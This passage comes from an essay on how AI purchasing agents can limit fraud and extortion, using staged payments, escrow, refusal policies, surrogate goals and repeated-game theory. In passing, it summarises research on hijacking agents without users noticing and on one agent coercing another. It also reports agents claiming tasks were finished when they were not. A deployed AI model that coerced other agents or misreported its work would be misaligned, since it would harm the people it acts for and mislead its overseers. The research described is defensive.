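Microsoft's simulated market ended at payment, with no deliveries or refunds, so a customer's agent could protect itself only by choosing well. The bakery's agent can also match each invoice to an order and a delivery, and confirm who is asking for the money. Shapira and colleagues warn that a name on a screen doesn't prove anyone's authority, so the bakery should rely on a signature or a phone number it already holds. In several of their cases, agents reported a task as finished when the state of the system showed otherwise, so the bakery should use a warehouse scanner, not the agent's summary, to confirm that 200 sacks arrived.

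Checks are of little use to a buyer who has already paid in full. If the bakery pays in advance for £10,000 of flour, a mill that never meant to deliver gains £10,000. If the mill delivers first, a dishonest bakery could keep the flour without paying. Splitting the order into 100 steps limits both risks. In each step, the bakery pays £100, the mill delivers £100 of flour, and the agent checks it before making the next payment. A cheating mill can keep at most one payment, so G falls from £10,000 to £100. A fraudster who has to spend more than £100 to set up a convincing seller account would lose money.

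The last few steps are still vulnerable. Say each step is £100 of flour, which costs the mill £90 to supply. If the mill keeps a payment and delivers nothing, it saves £90 but loses the £10 profit on every later step. With 50 steps left, it would give up £500 to save £90. With five left, it would give up only £50, so cheating pays. A bakery that expects this won't pay in advance for the last steps, but then the steps before them become the last ones. If both sides care only about money and never expect to trade again, this could repeat until no steps are left.

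The bakery can solve most of this by making smaller payments towards the end. If the mill's profit margin is 10 per cent, it gains nothing by cheating as long as each payment is at most a tenth of the money the bakery has left to spend. The bakery could pay £100 at a time until £900 is left, then £90, £81 and so on. After 156 payments in total, less than £1 remains, which isn't worth stealing if cheating costs the mill even a pound. If the mill's margin were thinner, the payments would have to be smaller, because the mill would have less profit to lose.

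Software can easily make 156 payments, but 156 lorry trips would cost more than most frauds. This method therefore suits goods that are cheap to deliver in small amounts, such as computing time or data. For flour, the bakery might instead make one payment per weekly delivery.

Nobody can deliver an oven in 100 useful pieces. For that, the bakery can use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive:

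1. The bakery pays £10,000 to the escrow holder.
2. The seller confirms that the money is there and ships the oven.
3. The bakery's agent checks the oven and tells the holder to release the payment.

A seller that doesn't ship the oven isn't paid, so it gains almost nothing by cheating. The bakery can't keep both the oven and the money either, provided the holder can tell whether the oven arrived. That requires a reliable delivery record or a mediator to settle disputes. The holder must also be honest, since it now has the £10,000 that the bakery didn't want to trust the seller with.

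If the escrow holder pays the seller or refunds the bakery only when both sides agree, a seller that shipped nothing can block the refund until the bakery gives it a share. The bakery's protection then depends on its agent refusing to give in to this extortion. A deadline that refunds the bakery automatically unless the seller proves delivery removes that leverage. Escrow also costs money and ties up the seller's cash. A fee of 1 per cent on this purchase would be £100, which is also the most a cheat could take if the exchange were split into 100 equal steps.

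### Redundancy and recovery

Some attackers want to do damage, or to be paid for not doing it. The seller's agent that demands a priority fee is relying on the bakery needing its order system. If the bakery can take orders by phone, buy from a second mill and restore yesterday's records within an hour, the threatened flood of junk orders would do little harm, so the attacker can expect to get little by threatening it.

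Backups work only if the agent can't destroy them. The agent that reset its own email account controlled its whole machine, so a backup stored there would have been at risk too. The bakery also has to notice the attack in time, because backups kept for a week can't undo a change discovered after a month. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Backups also can't make a leaked password secret again.

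Redundancy, such as requiring a second model to approve each large payment, can also lower an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of fooling either model. If the two failed independently, the attacker would fool both only 0.04 per cent of the time. But attacks often work on more than one model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on an earlier round of Gray Swan's contests, Zou said that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks carry over to a different model. At those rates, the chance of fooling both is between 0.3 and 1 per cent, which is lower than 2 per cent but well above 0.04.

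The second check is more valuable if it fails in a different way from the first. A simple program that compares the account number on an invoice with the one on file doesn't follow instructions in the invoice, so an attacker can't hijack it by planting them there. But it also stops every genuine change of account until a person has confirmed it. Spare capacity has drawbacks too, even if nobody ever attacks, since a second mill may charge more for small orders and a week's reserve of flour takes up storage space.

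## Can an agent defeat threats by refusing to give in?

Backups and a second mill reduce the harm an extortionist can do to the bakery, while refusing to pay denies the extortionist the payment. A threat made for gain is worth making only if the target might give in, so a seller's agent that is certain the bakery will refuse has no reason to threaten it.

Suppose the seller's agent demands a £300 priority fee and threatens to flood the order system with junk. Sending the demand costs it £10. The flood would cost it another £40 and would cost the bakery £600. If y is the chance that the bakery pays, and the seller's agent always carries out its threat after a refusal, it expects to make

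300y − 40(1 − y) − 10

A seller's agent that carries out its threats makes a profit only if more than about 15 per cent of buyers pay. One that bluffs saves the £40 cost of carrying out a threat, so it makes a profit if more than one buyer in 30 pays. A buyer's agent that refuses nine times in ten will therefore deter a seller that would carry out its threat, but not one that is bluffing. An agent known never to pay deters both.

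Refusing is harder once a demand has arrived. If the bakery is sure that refusing will lead to the flood, paying £300 is cheaper than losing £600. An agent that decides case by case will pay whenever it thinks the flood is more likely than not. Refusal therefore deters threats only as a standing policy, which requires the kind of commitment that makes a threat of punishment believable.

### When refusal doesn't remove the motive

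Even a firm policy of refusing can fail if the seller's agent doubts it. If that agent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the bakery will pay, it expects to make £18 and goes ahead. The bakery refuses, suffers the flood and loses £600. Even if the bakery announces its policy, a single quiet payment to save a busy Christmas week would give sellers good reason to doubt it. A developer that puts the same model into thousands of agents may find it easier to convince sellers, because a seller that tries twenty of those agents and gets nothing can guess how the rest will respond.

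A seller's agent may also attack a buyer that it knows will never pay, to scare other buyers into paying. Suppose it will deal with 200 more buyers, and news of the flood makes each of them two percentage points more likely to pay a £300 fee. The attack then brings in £1,200 on average and costs £40.

Refusal also fails against a threatener that committed itself first. A developer might build software that demands a fee from every buyer and floods everyone who refuses, without checking any buyer's policy. The bakery's refusal comes too late to change that decision, and both sides lose money. The developer would have been deterred only if it had expected most buyers to refuse. One bakery barely changes that expectation, so its refusal mostly protects other buyers, while the bakery bears the whole £600 loss.

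### Telling extortion from bargaining

An agent that refuses extortion has to recognise it. The bakery's agent can ask what the other side would do if it had no hope of influencing the bakery, because an extortionist would then have no reason to carry out its threat. A mill might say that it will sell its flour to a hotel chain unless the bakery pays more. If the hotel chain has offered a higher price, the mill would sell to it anyway, so this is ordinary bargaining. A threat to flood an order system with junk is extortion, unless the sender wants to do harm for its own sake.

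An agent that refuses every demand that comes with an "or else" would turn down fair deals. Suppose the bakery pays £500 a week for flour, and the mill, whose own costs have risen, says it will stop delivering unless it gets £540. The next cheapest mill charges £560. Such an agent would switch suppliers, and the bakery would pay £20 a week more than the first mill's new price, or about £1,000 a year. The agent would also refuse to pay bills the bakery owes if a creditor warned that it would sue, and the bakery would end up in court.

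Some haggling fails the test too. If the mill's costs haven't changed and it would still profit at £500, stopping deliveries would lose it money, so it says it will stop only to raise the price. Most people would still call this bargaining. It differs from the flood because losing the mill leaves the bakery roughly where it would have been if the two had never met, while the flood leaves it worse off. This distinction is less clear if the bakery has come to depend on the mill. A workable rule for most cases is to pay nothing to avoid a harm outside the trade, and otherwise to take the best offer available, including from another supplier.

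Language models haven't always drawn this line well. In preliminary tests for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) found that some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, like "suspend your campaign or I'll spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas", as readily as to harmful ones. They suggest that the models had seen few pointless threats in their training text, where a person who makes an odd threat usually has some reason to think it will work. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

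### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

Since 1973, the United States has refused to make concessions to terrorists holding Americans. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) describes how that policy began. Gunmen from the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked about the crisis, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's answer became general policy without any review of whether it would deter anyone.

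Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking for the American research organisation RAND since the 1970s, thinks refusal should logically deter kidnappers, but he found little historical evidence that it does. Some kidnappers don't know about the policy, and others don't believe it. They have had reason to doubt it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help freeing hostages in Lebanon. The captors released some hostages as the arms arrived, but kidnappers took more.

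Jenkins thinks the most important reason is that many kidnappers are indifferent to the American government's refusal, because they want something it isn't being asked to provide. Criminal gangs want cash, and families and employers often pay it, which Washington discourages but doesn't prevent. Terrorists may want publicity, or concessions from another government. Some groups kill one hostage to frighten those who might pay for the others, as the seller's agent might flood one bakery to intimidate 200 buyers.

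Other evidence suggests that paying does encourage kidnapping. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) looked for shifts in the rate of kidnapping among three groups of countries that differed in how often kidnappers won concessions. Jenkins describes the groups as the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. The paper estimates that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013. Even in American cases, kidnappers won concessions about 11 per cent of the time after 2001, compared with about 24 per cent for the countries that reportedly pay.

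Two other studies found no sign that refusal protects a country's citizens. In 2015, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center found little evidence that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that Americans and Britons were no better protected than other Westerners. Refusal may also have made captivity more dangerous. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten EU hostages, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Jenkins warns that the policy explains only part of the gap, since these groups were also at war with the United States.

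These findings conflict less than they seem to. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can reach, a French ransom encourages them to take another foreigner, who may be American, and an American refusal discourages them from taking anyone. Comparing nationalities would then show no benefit from refusing, even if ransoms encourage kidnapping overall. Hidden car trackers similarly protect owners who don't have one. This explanation can't fully reconcile the studies, because Brandt and colleagues found that the effects differed by nationality. Jenkins calls for more detailed analysis. He has too few cases to settle the matter himself, because terrorists and gangs kidnapped only about eight Americans a year between 1970 and 2016.

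Refusal can also shift the demand to somebody else. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins admits that he is on "soft ground", but concludes that there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it. Similarly, an extortionist that gets nothing from the bakery's agent might threaten the bakery's manager, who hasn't adopted the agent's policy.

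Jenkins found that the fate of the kidnappers had the biggest influence on how common kidnapping was. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet such kidnappings are fairly uncommon because the kidnappers are likely to be caught and face long sentences. Kidnapping declined in several countries when the authorities destroyed the groups responsible, sometimes with great brutality.

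### Fewer ransomware payments, more attacks

Ransomware is closer to what an AI agent will face. Attackers lock a victim's files until it pays, steal its data and threaten to publish it, or do both. Several organisations track how many victims pay. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, counts its own clients. Paganini (2025), in *Ransomware payments hit record low*, and Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* report its figures for 2024 and 2025, and Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) extends them to the second quarter of 2026. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, works from the number of attacks that gangs claim, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives its results. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos surveyed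 2,158 security and IT leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had been hit.

| Who was counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|
| Coveware's clients | 28% in early 2024; 23% in the third quarter of 2025; a new low in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Coveware's clients whose data was only stolen | 19% in the third quarter of 2025; 15% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Attacks claimed by gangs (Chainalysis) | 78.9% in 2022; 72.2% in 2023; 63.8% in 2024; 28.8% in 2025 |
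| Surveyed victims whose data was locked (Sophos) | 48% in 2026; roughly 50% on average over four years |

The figures differ on how much has changed. Coveware's clients have had expert advice, which probably makes them less likely to pay. Chainalysis's rate would fall if gangs claimed more attacks that never happened, even if real victims paid as often as before. Sophos found hardly any change, but it counted only organisations whose data the attackers had locked. Victims whose data was stolen but not locked do seem to be refusing more often.

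Attackers haven't given up. Chainalysis's data show 50 per cent more claimed attacks in 2025. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* puts total payments that year at about $820 million and the median payment at $59,556, up 368 per cent. According to Computing, the total barely changed because the victims who did pay paid more. If these figures are right, the average income from a claimed attack fell by about a third. The bakery example shows why attackers might carry on despite that loss. At a 28.8 per cent chance of payment, the seller's agent would still make about £48 on average from each £300 demand.

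Attackers have also looked for victims who are more likely to pay. In the second quarter of 2026, a group called Silent Ransom stole confidential records from prominent law firms and threatened to publish them. Payments to the group helped raise the average payment among Coveware's clients by 176 per cent to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. Other groups target mid-sized companies and demand less.

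Refusing is easier when paying buys little. In February 2024, police took down the LockBit gang and found that it had kept data it promised victims it would delete. In June 2026, attackers stole customer records through Klue, a software company. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group still had samples of it and the victims' names. A victim can usually tell whether a gang has unlocked its files, but it can't check that the gang has deleted every copy of what it stole. This may explain why fewer victims pay when a gang steals their data without locking it. If the threat against the bakery were to leak its recipes, its agent would lose very little by refusing, and an extortionist would know this.

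### When one language model pressures another

An AI agent may have to answer a threat in seconds, while human victims of a ransom demand can take weeks and consult lawyers. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how language-model agents respond when another agent is instructed to coerce them. In one task, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The coercing assistant won its preferred slot in 53.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.7 per cent when it was instructed to negotiate fairly. But 44.7 per cent of the coercive negotiations ended without a meeting, which was worse for both users. That figure may be too high, because these negotiations were cut off after eight turns instead of twelve.

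Coercion brought little benefit overall. Smith and colleagues gave the coercing assistant a score of 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for an undesirable slot or no deal. At the reported rates, it would average about 0.54, barely more than the 0.5 it would get by always settling for a compromise. Most of the failures to reach a deal came when the other assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such targets tended to offer a compromise slot instead of conceding, while the coercing assistant held out for its preferred slot. Refusing the demand while leaving a fair offer open was a sensible policy, but the target's user still ended up without a meeting.

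Reviewers were harder to coerce. In three other tasks, one agent asked another to approve a proposal that the reviewer's written guidelines gave it grounds to reject. Instructing the first agent to coerce the reviewer raised approvals by 5.7 percentage points on average. The increase was about 14 points for computer code and about 9 for a research report, but there was no detectable increase for a plan that raised data-protection problems. Part of the increase may come from persistence, because coercing agents could try again after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. But Sonnet 4.6, one of the models told to coerce, refused 95 percent of the time, which lowered the average, so a determined attacker might raise approvals by more than 5.7 points.

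One possible reason for the difference between the tasks is that the reviewers had a written standard to apply, while the assistants only had preferences to trade off. If so, the bakery's agent would find it easier to turn down a priority fee with instructions never to pay one. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and Smith and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Redirecting a threat at something harmless

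When refusal fails to deter, the bakery can lose £600, and that loss tempts principals to give in. A surrogate goal is meant to prevent the harm even if threats are still made. It is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that threats target something the principal doesn't care about. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017.

The bakery could tell its agent to treat the seller burning £40 of its own money as exactly as bad as a flood of junk orders, which would also cost the seller £40. A seller's agent that understands this can threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting the fee. If the bakery's agent refuses and the seller carries out the threat, the seller loses £40 and the bakery's order system keeps running.

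| What happens after the demand | Seller | Bakery, if the threat is a flood | Bakery, if the threat is burning £40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery's agent pays | Gains £300 | Loses £300 | Loses £300 |
| The agent refuses and the seller carries out the threat | Loses £40 | Loses £600 | Loses nothing |
| The agent refuses and the seller drops the threat | No change | No change | No change |

If the agent pays one time in five and the seller always carries out its threats, the bakery's expected loss from a demand falls from £540 to £60. The seller's results are the same in every row. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied safe Pareto improvements, which hold however the agents go on to play, so the principals don't have to predict who will give in. Surrogate goals are a special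 case.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal, unlike a policy of never giving in, doesn't make the threatener worse off, so the seller has no reason to resist it. The bakery also doesn't need to estimate how likely a threat is, as it would if it offered the seller a fixed sum to go away.

The surrogate goal works only if the agent actually cares as much about the burning as about the flood. Once the seller has switched to burning money, the bakery would be better off if its agent ignored the threat, and a seller that suspects the agent will do so will go back to the flood. Even a seller that trusts the agent has no reason to prefer burning, since both threats work equally well. The bakery could give it a reason by making the agent slightly less likely to yield to the flood, but if a seller has never heard of the surrogate goal, this only changes how the agent handles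 real threats. A seller that floods one bakery to impress 200 others would probably also stick with the flood, because the other buyers have no reason to fear someone burning money.

A surrogate goal reduces the damage from threats that are carried out, but it does not deter threats either. The seller's agent expects to make as much as before, so it will make as many demands, and the bakery will pay the fee as often.

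### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its online directory. The ordinary version of the threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. The surrogate version is to burn as much of the company's own money as the rumours would have cost it. A model passes if it gives in to the surrogate threat as often as it would normally give in to the ordinary one. They compared four methods:

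- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answers ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the matching ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation. Each step is a separate conversation.
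- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same, except that the model has had extra training in translating.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless might refuse it more readily. In the last step of the three-step method, the model sees only an ordinary threat, and if the earlier steps went well, it responds as it normally would.

Fine-tuning matched the models' normal behaviour best, the three-step methods came close behind, and prompting did much worse. The three-step approach had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested the models on 1,216 situations in which people might burn money but nobody was making a threat, because an agent with a surrogate goal shouldn't, for example, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The three-step approach changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage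 points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and prompting by just over 5 when the model could reason before answering, or more than 10 when it couldn't. Prompting also lowered some models' scores on general ability tests, while the other methods had little or no effect on them.

The models were already old when the results came out in April 2026. Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and it refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models were so reluctant to give in that the researchers adjusted the instructions to get a mixture of responses, because an agent that never gives in already treats both kinds of threat alike. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real agent could call the police or, if somebody threatened to spread rumours, publish a denial, and it isn't obvious what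 the equivalent response to a threat to burn a banknote would be.

These tests also had nobody playing the threatener. They show that a language model can treat a harmless threat as if it were harmful, but they don't show that a seller's agent would believe this and choose to burn its own money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

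## Can an agent that never punishes hold its own in repeated dealings?

The bakery buys flour from the same mill every week, so a mill that cheats today puts next week's order at risk. Game theorists study dealings like these with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties choose at the same time, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. Here, the bakery cooperates by paying in full and the mill by sending every sack. Either defects by sending less than it agreed. Each cell lists the bakery's payoff first, then the mill's.

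| | Mill cooperates | Mill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bakery defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other side does. So if the two meet only once, both defect and get 1 point, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

Suppose the mill starts sending short deliveries while the bakery still pays in full. The mill gets 3 and the bakery gets 0. If the bakery defects in response, both get 1. On the spoiling test, the mill's fall from 3 to 2 cancels its gain from cheating, and the further fall from 2 to 1 is a separate loss, the value of honest trade. On the secrecy test, the bakery would defect even if nobody ever found out, because defecting gives it a higher payoff. An experiment that offers only cooperation and defection can't show whether a player who defects in return is protecting itself or punishing.

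### When withdrawal is enough

Suppose the bakery cooperates until the mill cheats and then defects for ever, which in this game is permanent withdrawal. Let δ be the chance that there will be another round. A mill that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), so cheating doesn't pay if

δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2

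The bakery's threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Once both sides expect defection, the bakery would lose money by doing anything else. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) introduced this kind of threat, a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, explain that it can sustain any outcome that both sides prefer to the one-shot equilibrium, if they care enough about the future. In their own prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also becomes possible at exactly 1/2.

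Now both sides also have a third option, harming the other, for example by flooding its order system with junk. If only one side does this, it always gets 0 and the other always gets −1. If both do it, each gets −2.

| | Mill cooperates | Mill defects | Mill harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bakery cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **Bakery defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Bakery harms** | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

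The mill always gains 1 point from cheating, so it is deterred when its expected loss is at least that large. If the bakery threatens to harm a cheating mill for ever, the mill stands to lose 3 points in every later round instead of 1, so the threat works when δ is at least 1/4.

| Chance of another round | Later rounds expected | Mill's loss if the bakery withdraws | Mill's loss if the bakery harms it |
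|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

Between 1/4 and 1/2, only the threat of harm deters the mill. But once the mill has cheated, the bakery gets 0 a round by harming it and would get 1 by withdrawing, so the threat to harm it forever isn't credible.

There is also only a narrow range of cases in which the threat of harm deters a seller and withdrawal does not. It covers sellers with whom the bakery expects between a third of a further deal and one further deal, such as somebody selling it a second-hand oven. Withdrawal already deters a mill that delivers every week. The bakery can get the same result with the oven seller by paying in stages, which reduces the gain from cheating. If that cuts the seller's gain from 1 point to a third of a point, withdrawal alone works from δ = 1/4. A larger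 prize raises both thresholds. A mill that could get 11 points by cheating once, instead of 3, would cheat unless δ was at least 0.9 under withdrawal or 0.75 under harm. A large prize therefore makes threats of harm useful in more cases, and it also makes splitting the payment into smaller amounts more useful.

### What harmful options do to everyone's guarantee

A party's security payoff is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other party does. In the original game it is 1, because a party that always defects never gets less. In the extended game it falls to −1, because the other party can always choose to harm. The bakery's restraint doesn't change that, because the mill still has the harmful option.

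The folk theorem shows why the security payoff matters. If the players care enough about the future, they can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each of them more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In these two games, that lowest payoff equals the security payoff. A harmful option extends the range of sustainable payoffs downwards, though the theorem doesn't predict which outcome will happen.

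For example, a mill could announce that it will send short deliveries every week, that it expects full payment anyway, and that it will flood the order system forever if the bakery objects. The bakery gets 0 a round if it submits. If it refuses, it gets 1 once and then −1 a round, so submitting is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/2. This extortion would fail in the original game, where the bakery can always get 1 by defecting. So the harmful option that keeps mills honest at δ = 0.4 can keep a bakery under extortion at δ = 0.9. Denial raises the payoff the bakery can guarantee itself. If backups and a second mill let it get 0.5 a round during a flood instead of −1, refusing is better than submitting at any δ.

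In the simplest form of the folk theorem, the other players hold a cheat down forever, which Fudenberg and Maskin note may not be in the punishers' interest. For two players, they solve this with a short, mutual punishment. After any cheating, each side holds the other to its lowest payoff for a set number of rounds, and then both return to cooperating. If either side doesn't do its part, the punishment starts again. In the extended game, one round is long enough. The bakery and the mill harm each other once, get −2 each, and resume trade. The bakery carries out the punishment because backing out would only delay the return to 2 points a round. This makes the harmful threat believable from δ = 1/4, the same figure as before.

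So an agent doesn't need a taste for revenge to make a harmful threat credible. But the arrangement requires a cheated bakery to accept further damage from the mill that cheated it, and both would gain by agreeing to skip the punishment. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue more generally that if punishing one player hurts the others, the players may renegotiate after a defection and never carry out the punishment. This objection also applies to permanent withdrawal, since the bakery loses 1 point a round by refusing to forgive.

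The bakery can avoid the problem if its response leaves it better off than forgiving would. After a short delivery, it underpays until the mill has delivered in full once, then returns to paying in full. In the round when the mill makes amends, the mill gets 0 and the bakery gets 3. A mill that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, so this response deters cheating when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for permanent withdrawal. The bakery has no reason to skip the repayment, and a mill whose lorry broke down has one bad week instead of losing its customer for ever. But the bakery now profits when a delivery is short, so the mill needs a record that both sides trust, such as a scan at the warehouse door, to be sure that the bakery isn't inventing missing sacks.

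### Contracts with a known end

All these calculations assume that nobody knows which round is the last. If both sides know that trade stops after 52 weeks, cooperation can unravel from the last week backwards, as it could with payments in stages. But Fudenberg and Maskin point out that experience and experiments suggest people often cooperate in long games with a fixed end.

Economists have explained this by supposing that each side thinks there is a small chance that the other isn't purely calculating. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's versions, the unusual player cooperates until somebody cheats, then returns to the one-shot equilibrium. Suppose the mill thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the bakery's agent is this kind of player. With 29 weeks left, the mill can expect at least 31 points if it cooperates until somebody cheats, and at most 31 if it cheats now. It therefore cooperates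 for at least the first 24 weeks of the contract.

Fudenberg and Maskin call such a player "crazy", but it never harms anyone and is unusual only in keeping its side of the bargain in the last week, when a calculating agent would cheat. A developer could build one on purpose and publish the rule it follows.

### Leaving a cheat and choosing a partner

In the prisoner's dilemma, the bakery is stuck with the same mill. A real bakery can leave, and if it finds an honest mill it gets 2 a round instead of the 1 it would get by staying and defecting. Leaving is then better for the bakery than any response inside the game, but it deters the first mill only if that mill can't easily find another customer to cheat. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes models in which either party can leave at any time and the next partner knows nothing about the past. Cooperation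 survives there only if starting again involves some loss, for example because new partners trade small amounts until they trust each other.

If buyers can see how sellers have behaved, they can choose the honest ones. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested partner choice with simple programs that learned by trial and error to maximise their own scores in a prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers paired the programs at random, they learned to defect every time. When each program could choose its partner after seeing what every other program had done in its last game, most of them learned to cooperate after about 15,000 episodes.

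By about episode 2,500, the programs had learned to seek out partners who had cooperated, then cheat them. From about episode 5,000, the cheated programs learned to defect against known cheats, and exploitation fell sharply. The programs finally settled on something like tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move. Partner choice on its own therefore first helped programs find others to cheat, and cooperation took over only when the victims stopped cooperating with cheats. Programs in this experiment couldn't refuse to play when chosen, so defecting was their only form of self-defence. We can't tell whether refusal would have replaced retaliation if it had been an option.

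Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, noticed another weakness, which Anastassacos and colleagues hadn't explored. Because programs could see only the last move, a cheat could cooperate now and then to look trustworthy, then go back to exploiting its partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi also argue that reputation and partner choice sustain cooperation in small groups but have a negligible effect in large ones, and that punishment explains cooperation on a larger scale.

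In one set of experiments, learning programs could pay to reduce the payoff of a partner (direct punishment) or of a program that had dealt with someone else (third-party punishment). Direct punishment helped cooperation emerge, and worked better when combined with partner choice and reputation. Using both kinds of punishment produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes, while programs that used only direct punishment earned significantly more in total than those that relied on third-party punishment. This is evidence against relying on withdrawal alone. But the programs could also punish unjustly, and an agent competing to be chosen as a partner has a reason to, because hurting an honest rival may make the agent look better. The programs also had no checks, escrow or second suppliers, so we can learn little from these results about an agent that has them.

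### Cheats who come back under new names

To choose its partners, an agent has to know who they are. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who pretended in an online support group to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the group found her out, she moved to other groups and started again. A seller's agent could do the same on a marketplace by opening another account.

The model randomly pairs players from a large population each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and newcomers replace the players who leave each round. If players can't change their names, they can sustain cooperation with the mild rule of defecting against anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperating with everybody else, including newcomers. If players can change names freely, this fails because a cheat can come back as a newcomer.

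In theory, it still works for everyone to defect against everyone forever once anybody cheats. But then a single mistyped order or a single malicious player is enough to end all cooperation.

The more practical alternative is for established players to defect against newcomers some of the time while the newcomers cooperate, so that a player loses by abandoning a good name and starting again. Friedman and Resnick show that if a fraction α of the players leaves each round, this loses about α / (2 − α) of the value of full cooperation. If players stay ten rounds on average, the loss is about 5 per cent. They also prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. Most of the loss falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

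A single bakery has little reason to avoid new suppliers. Suppose 100 new accounts offer flour, and 10 belong to cheats who have returned under new names. If an honest trade is worth 2 points to the bakery, a cheated one 0 and no trade 1, buying from all 100 brings in 180 points and avoiding them brings in 100. The bakery should trust newcomers as long as fewer than half are cheats. But if every buyer does this, sellers can profit by cheating and then changing their names, and the share of cheats will grow.

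The dues can take the form of going first in a trade instead of suffering a defection. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear, and traders of playing cards who expect a trader without a reputation to send a card first. The bakery could likewise pay new mills after delivery and established ones in advance. An honest new mill then loses only the use of its money for a few days, although it also has to trust the bakery to pay.

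Entry fees can achieve the same result. The false invoice in the earlier example earned £40 on average, so a £40 charge for every new account would remove the profit from using an account for a single fraud. Friedman and Resnick object that people value money differently. A fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out an honest seller with little money.

One proposed way to stop sellers from escaping a bad reputation under a new name is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person only one for a particular marketplace, and a cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify it without learning which name the person chose. Sellers who refuse to use one reveal that they want to be able to disappear. For AI agents, the marketplace would also have to decide who counts as a person. If each copy of a seller's agent can get its own identifier,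 a firm with a thousand copies can get a thousand identifiers and drop any that earns a bad reputation.

### Why withdrawal can hit the innocent

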